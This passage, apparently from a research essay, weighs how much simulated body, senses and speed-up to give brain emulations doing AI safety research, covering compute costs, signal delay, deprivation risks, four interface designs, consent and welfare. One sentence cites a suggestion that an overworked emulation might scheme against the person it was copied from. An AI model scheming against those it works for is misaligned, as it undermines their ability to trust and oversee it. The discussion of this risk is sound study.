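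Counting operations probably overstates how much hardware the body would add. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now memory and the connections between chips, not processing power. The H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory and does about 67 TFLOPS in ordinary arithmetic. The roadmap's 10^15 model, the brain model that takes the least computing, needs 50 terabytes of memory, which would fill 625 of these chips. Together they could do about 42,000 TFLOPS, while the brain would use 1,000 and the body and world 500. The body could therefore run on processing capacity that would otherwise go unused.

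### Running faster than a living brain

If a mind runs 100 times faster than a living brain, its simulated body and world have to run 100 times faster too. All three then need 100 times as much computing, so the body's share of the total stays the same. In the Future Thinkers interview *The Age of Em*, Hanson says that running twice as fast means paying twice as much for hardware and energy. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that someone running at double speed needs about twice the computing power but roughly the same memory.

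The idle capacity therefore runs out as speed rises. In the example with 625 chips, the brain, body and world could run about 28 times faster than real time before they used all the processing power. Above that speed, the full 50 percent would apply. A minimal interface saves the most when the mind runs very fast and its brain model needs very little computation.

Signals also have less time to travel. Hanson calculates that people running 1,000 times faster than normal could meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their hardware were within 15 kilometres of each other. The reasoning is

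greatest distance = speed of light × tolerable delay ÷ (2 × speed-up)

where the 2 allows for the signal to go out and back. Hanson's figure corresponds to a delay of a tenth of a second, about a person's reaction time. A picture that follows the head has to arrive much sooner. The most sensitive person in Jerald's headset experiment noticed differences of 3 milliseconds, which would put the limit at 450 metres. A fast person's simulated body would need to run close to their brain, ideally in the same building.

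Speed causes more trouble with anything outside the simulation. To someone running 100 times faster than normal, a robot arm that takes half a second to pick up a cup would seem to take 50 seconds, and a one-minute wait for a living colleague's answer would feel like an hour and 40 minutes. For physical work, Hanson proposes a smaller body, since small limbs can move faster. He calculates that a body 7 millimetres tall could keep up with a mind running 260 times faster than normal, though it would be of little use with ordinary laboratory equipment.

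Computers would seem slow too. Salamon counts this as an advantage, because researchers could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were testing. But a week-long experiment would feel like nearly two years, and long monotonous waits are hard on people. Engineers could spare the person this wait by slowing or pausing them until the results came in.

Text is a sensible way for an emulated person running at high speed to communicate with the outside world, because written messages don't need an immediate reply. But this doesn't justify restricting the rest of their environment to text. They could write to living colleagues from a well-furnished virtual office, with other fast people to talk to.

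### Four designs

The table compares four designs at normal speed, using the example figures above. In the text-only design, the person sees words on a blank background and answers by trying to move their fingers. In the second, they also see and hear a virtual office and have a visible body that they can move but not feel. The third adds touch, proprioception and balance, and the fourth adds heartbeat, breath, hormones and other internal signals. The evidence of risk comes from living people, all of whom kept more of their bodily signals than the first two designs provide.

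| Design | Computing | Work it permits | Over hours | Over weeks | Over years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Almost none | Short proofs, comments on drafts | False sights and sounds can start within minutes; nobody has tried losing the whole body | Blank surroundings impaired thinking within a week and left some people apathetic after two | No comparable case |
| Sight and sound | 400 TFLOPS, or about 31 with savings | Programming, mathematics, writing, meetings | Most headset users cope, but they can feel their own bodies | Waterman needed months to relearn basic movements | Waterman built a good life, but he kept balance and internal signals |
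| Full senses without internal signals | 500 TFLOPS, or a little over 31 with savings, plus touch | Also virtual laboratory work and skilled use of the hands | Fear might feel weaker; nobody has tested this directly | Missing hormones could cause depression | Some patients with autonomic failure hold jobs, but they have normal hormones and some internal signals |
| Full body | Probably only slightly more | The same, with the best chance of normal emotions | Badly timed signals can make things feel unreal | People adapt to many steady errors | Confinement disturbed four of six Mars-500 men, who had real bodies |

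Internal signals seem particularly bad to leave out, since they should take little computing and researchers would have to work out only once which ones the brain needs. Vision, sound and muscles take most of the computing, and engineers can simulate them in less detail without removing any of them entirely.

### The case for a minimal interface

A minimal interface is easiest to defend for very short tasks. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, to do most of the work. Many would exist for only about one subjective hour. That is too short for the apathy that can develop after two weeks, and many people find an hour in a flotation tank pleasant.

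If engineers saved the person's state in a full body and started each copy with only text, every copy would begin by losing its body in the middle of a thought. In Moffatt's experiment, a minute of delayed video made healthy people's surroundings feel less real. Deleting a copy would also erase any adjustment it had made, so the next copy would have to adjust from the beginning. Engineers could instead save a copy that had adapted to the minimal interface, but that copy would first have to live with the interface for as long as it took to adapt.

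Absorbing work might also help. Volunteers at McGill stopped seeing false images when they did multiplication, and people with depersonalization often feel better when their minds are busy. But an emulated researcher would still have time off, unless engineers ran the emulation only during working hours.

The best evidence that people can think well with a very limited body comes from disability. Waterman runs a business, KS has a law degree, and many locked-in patients say they are happy, so a limited body needn't prevent demanding work or a worthwhile life. But it could still be unreasonable to impose such losses on someone to save a fraction of a percent of the computing.

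### Judgement, consent and welfare

Safety researchers need to be able to come up with ideas and to feel alarm at dangerous results. The studies of deprivation and depersonalization suggest that a poor interface could weaken both abilities without anyone noticing.

Copying would make this worse. If 1,000 researchers started from the same saved state with the same crude body, they would probably have the same blind spots. Checking one another's work would catch random slips, but not a dulled sense of danger they all shared. Giving some reviewers full bodies, or using living reviewers, would be a better check.

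In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) writes that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, loyal and humane. Skimping on the simulated body puts that stability at risk. Poor treatment might also threaten loyalty. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that an emulation might scheme against the person it was copied from if that person forced it to work constantly.

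Meaningful consent is difficult to get. Hanson expects emulated workers to regard the end of a short-lived copy as something they have chosen not to remember, rather than as a death. Someone who holds that view might agree in advance to an unpleasant hour, but a copy would still have to live through it. If the copy could communicate only by text, it would have to type a request to stop, which a confused or panicking person might not be able to do. The software would need to monitor the brain model for distress and stop the emulation automatically.

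Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that AI development should avoid both creating dangerous systems and mistreating any that deserve moral consideration. Keeping emulated people in poor conditions to work on AI safety would mean accepting their mistreatment to try to avoid creating dangerous systems.

Competition could push employers towards such conditions. Shulman warned in 2010 that when small gains in productivity decide who survives, emulations may have to accept changes that raise the risk of insanity. But competition would favour a full body over a crude one if the full body raised output by more than it cost. With the 10^18 model, that takes only a 0.05 percent improvement. Employers might still miss a slow decline in judgement or mood if they counted only output per day.

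Speed and copying would also multiply any mistake. A thousand copies running 100 times faster than normal would together live through about 270 years in one day. Checking each copy's mood once a week in its own time would mean a check about every 100 minutes of real time.
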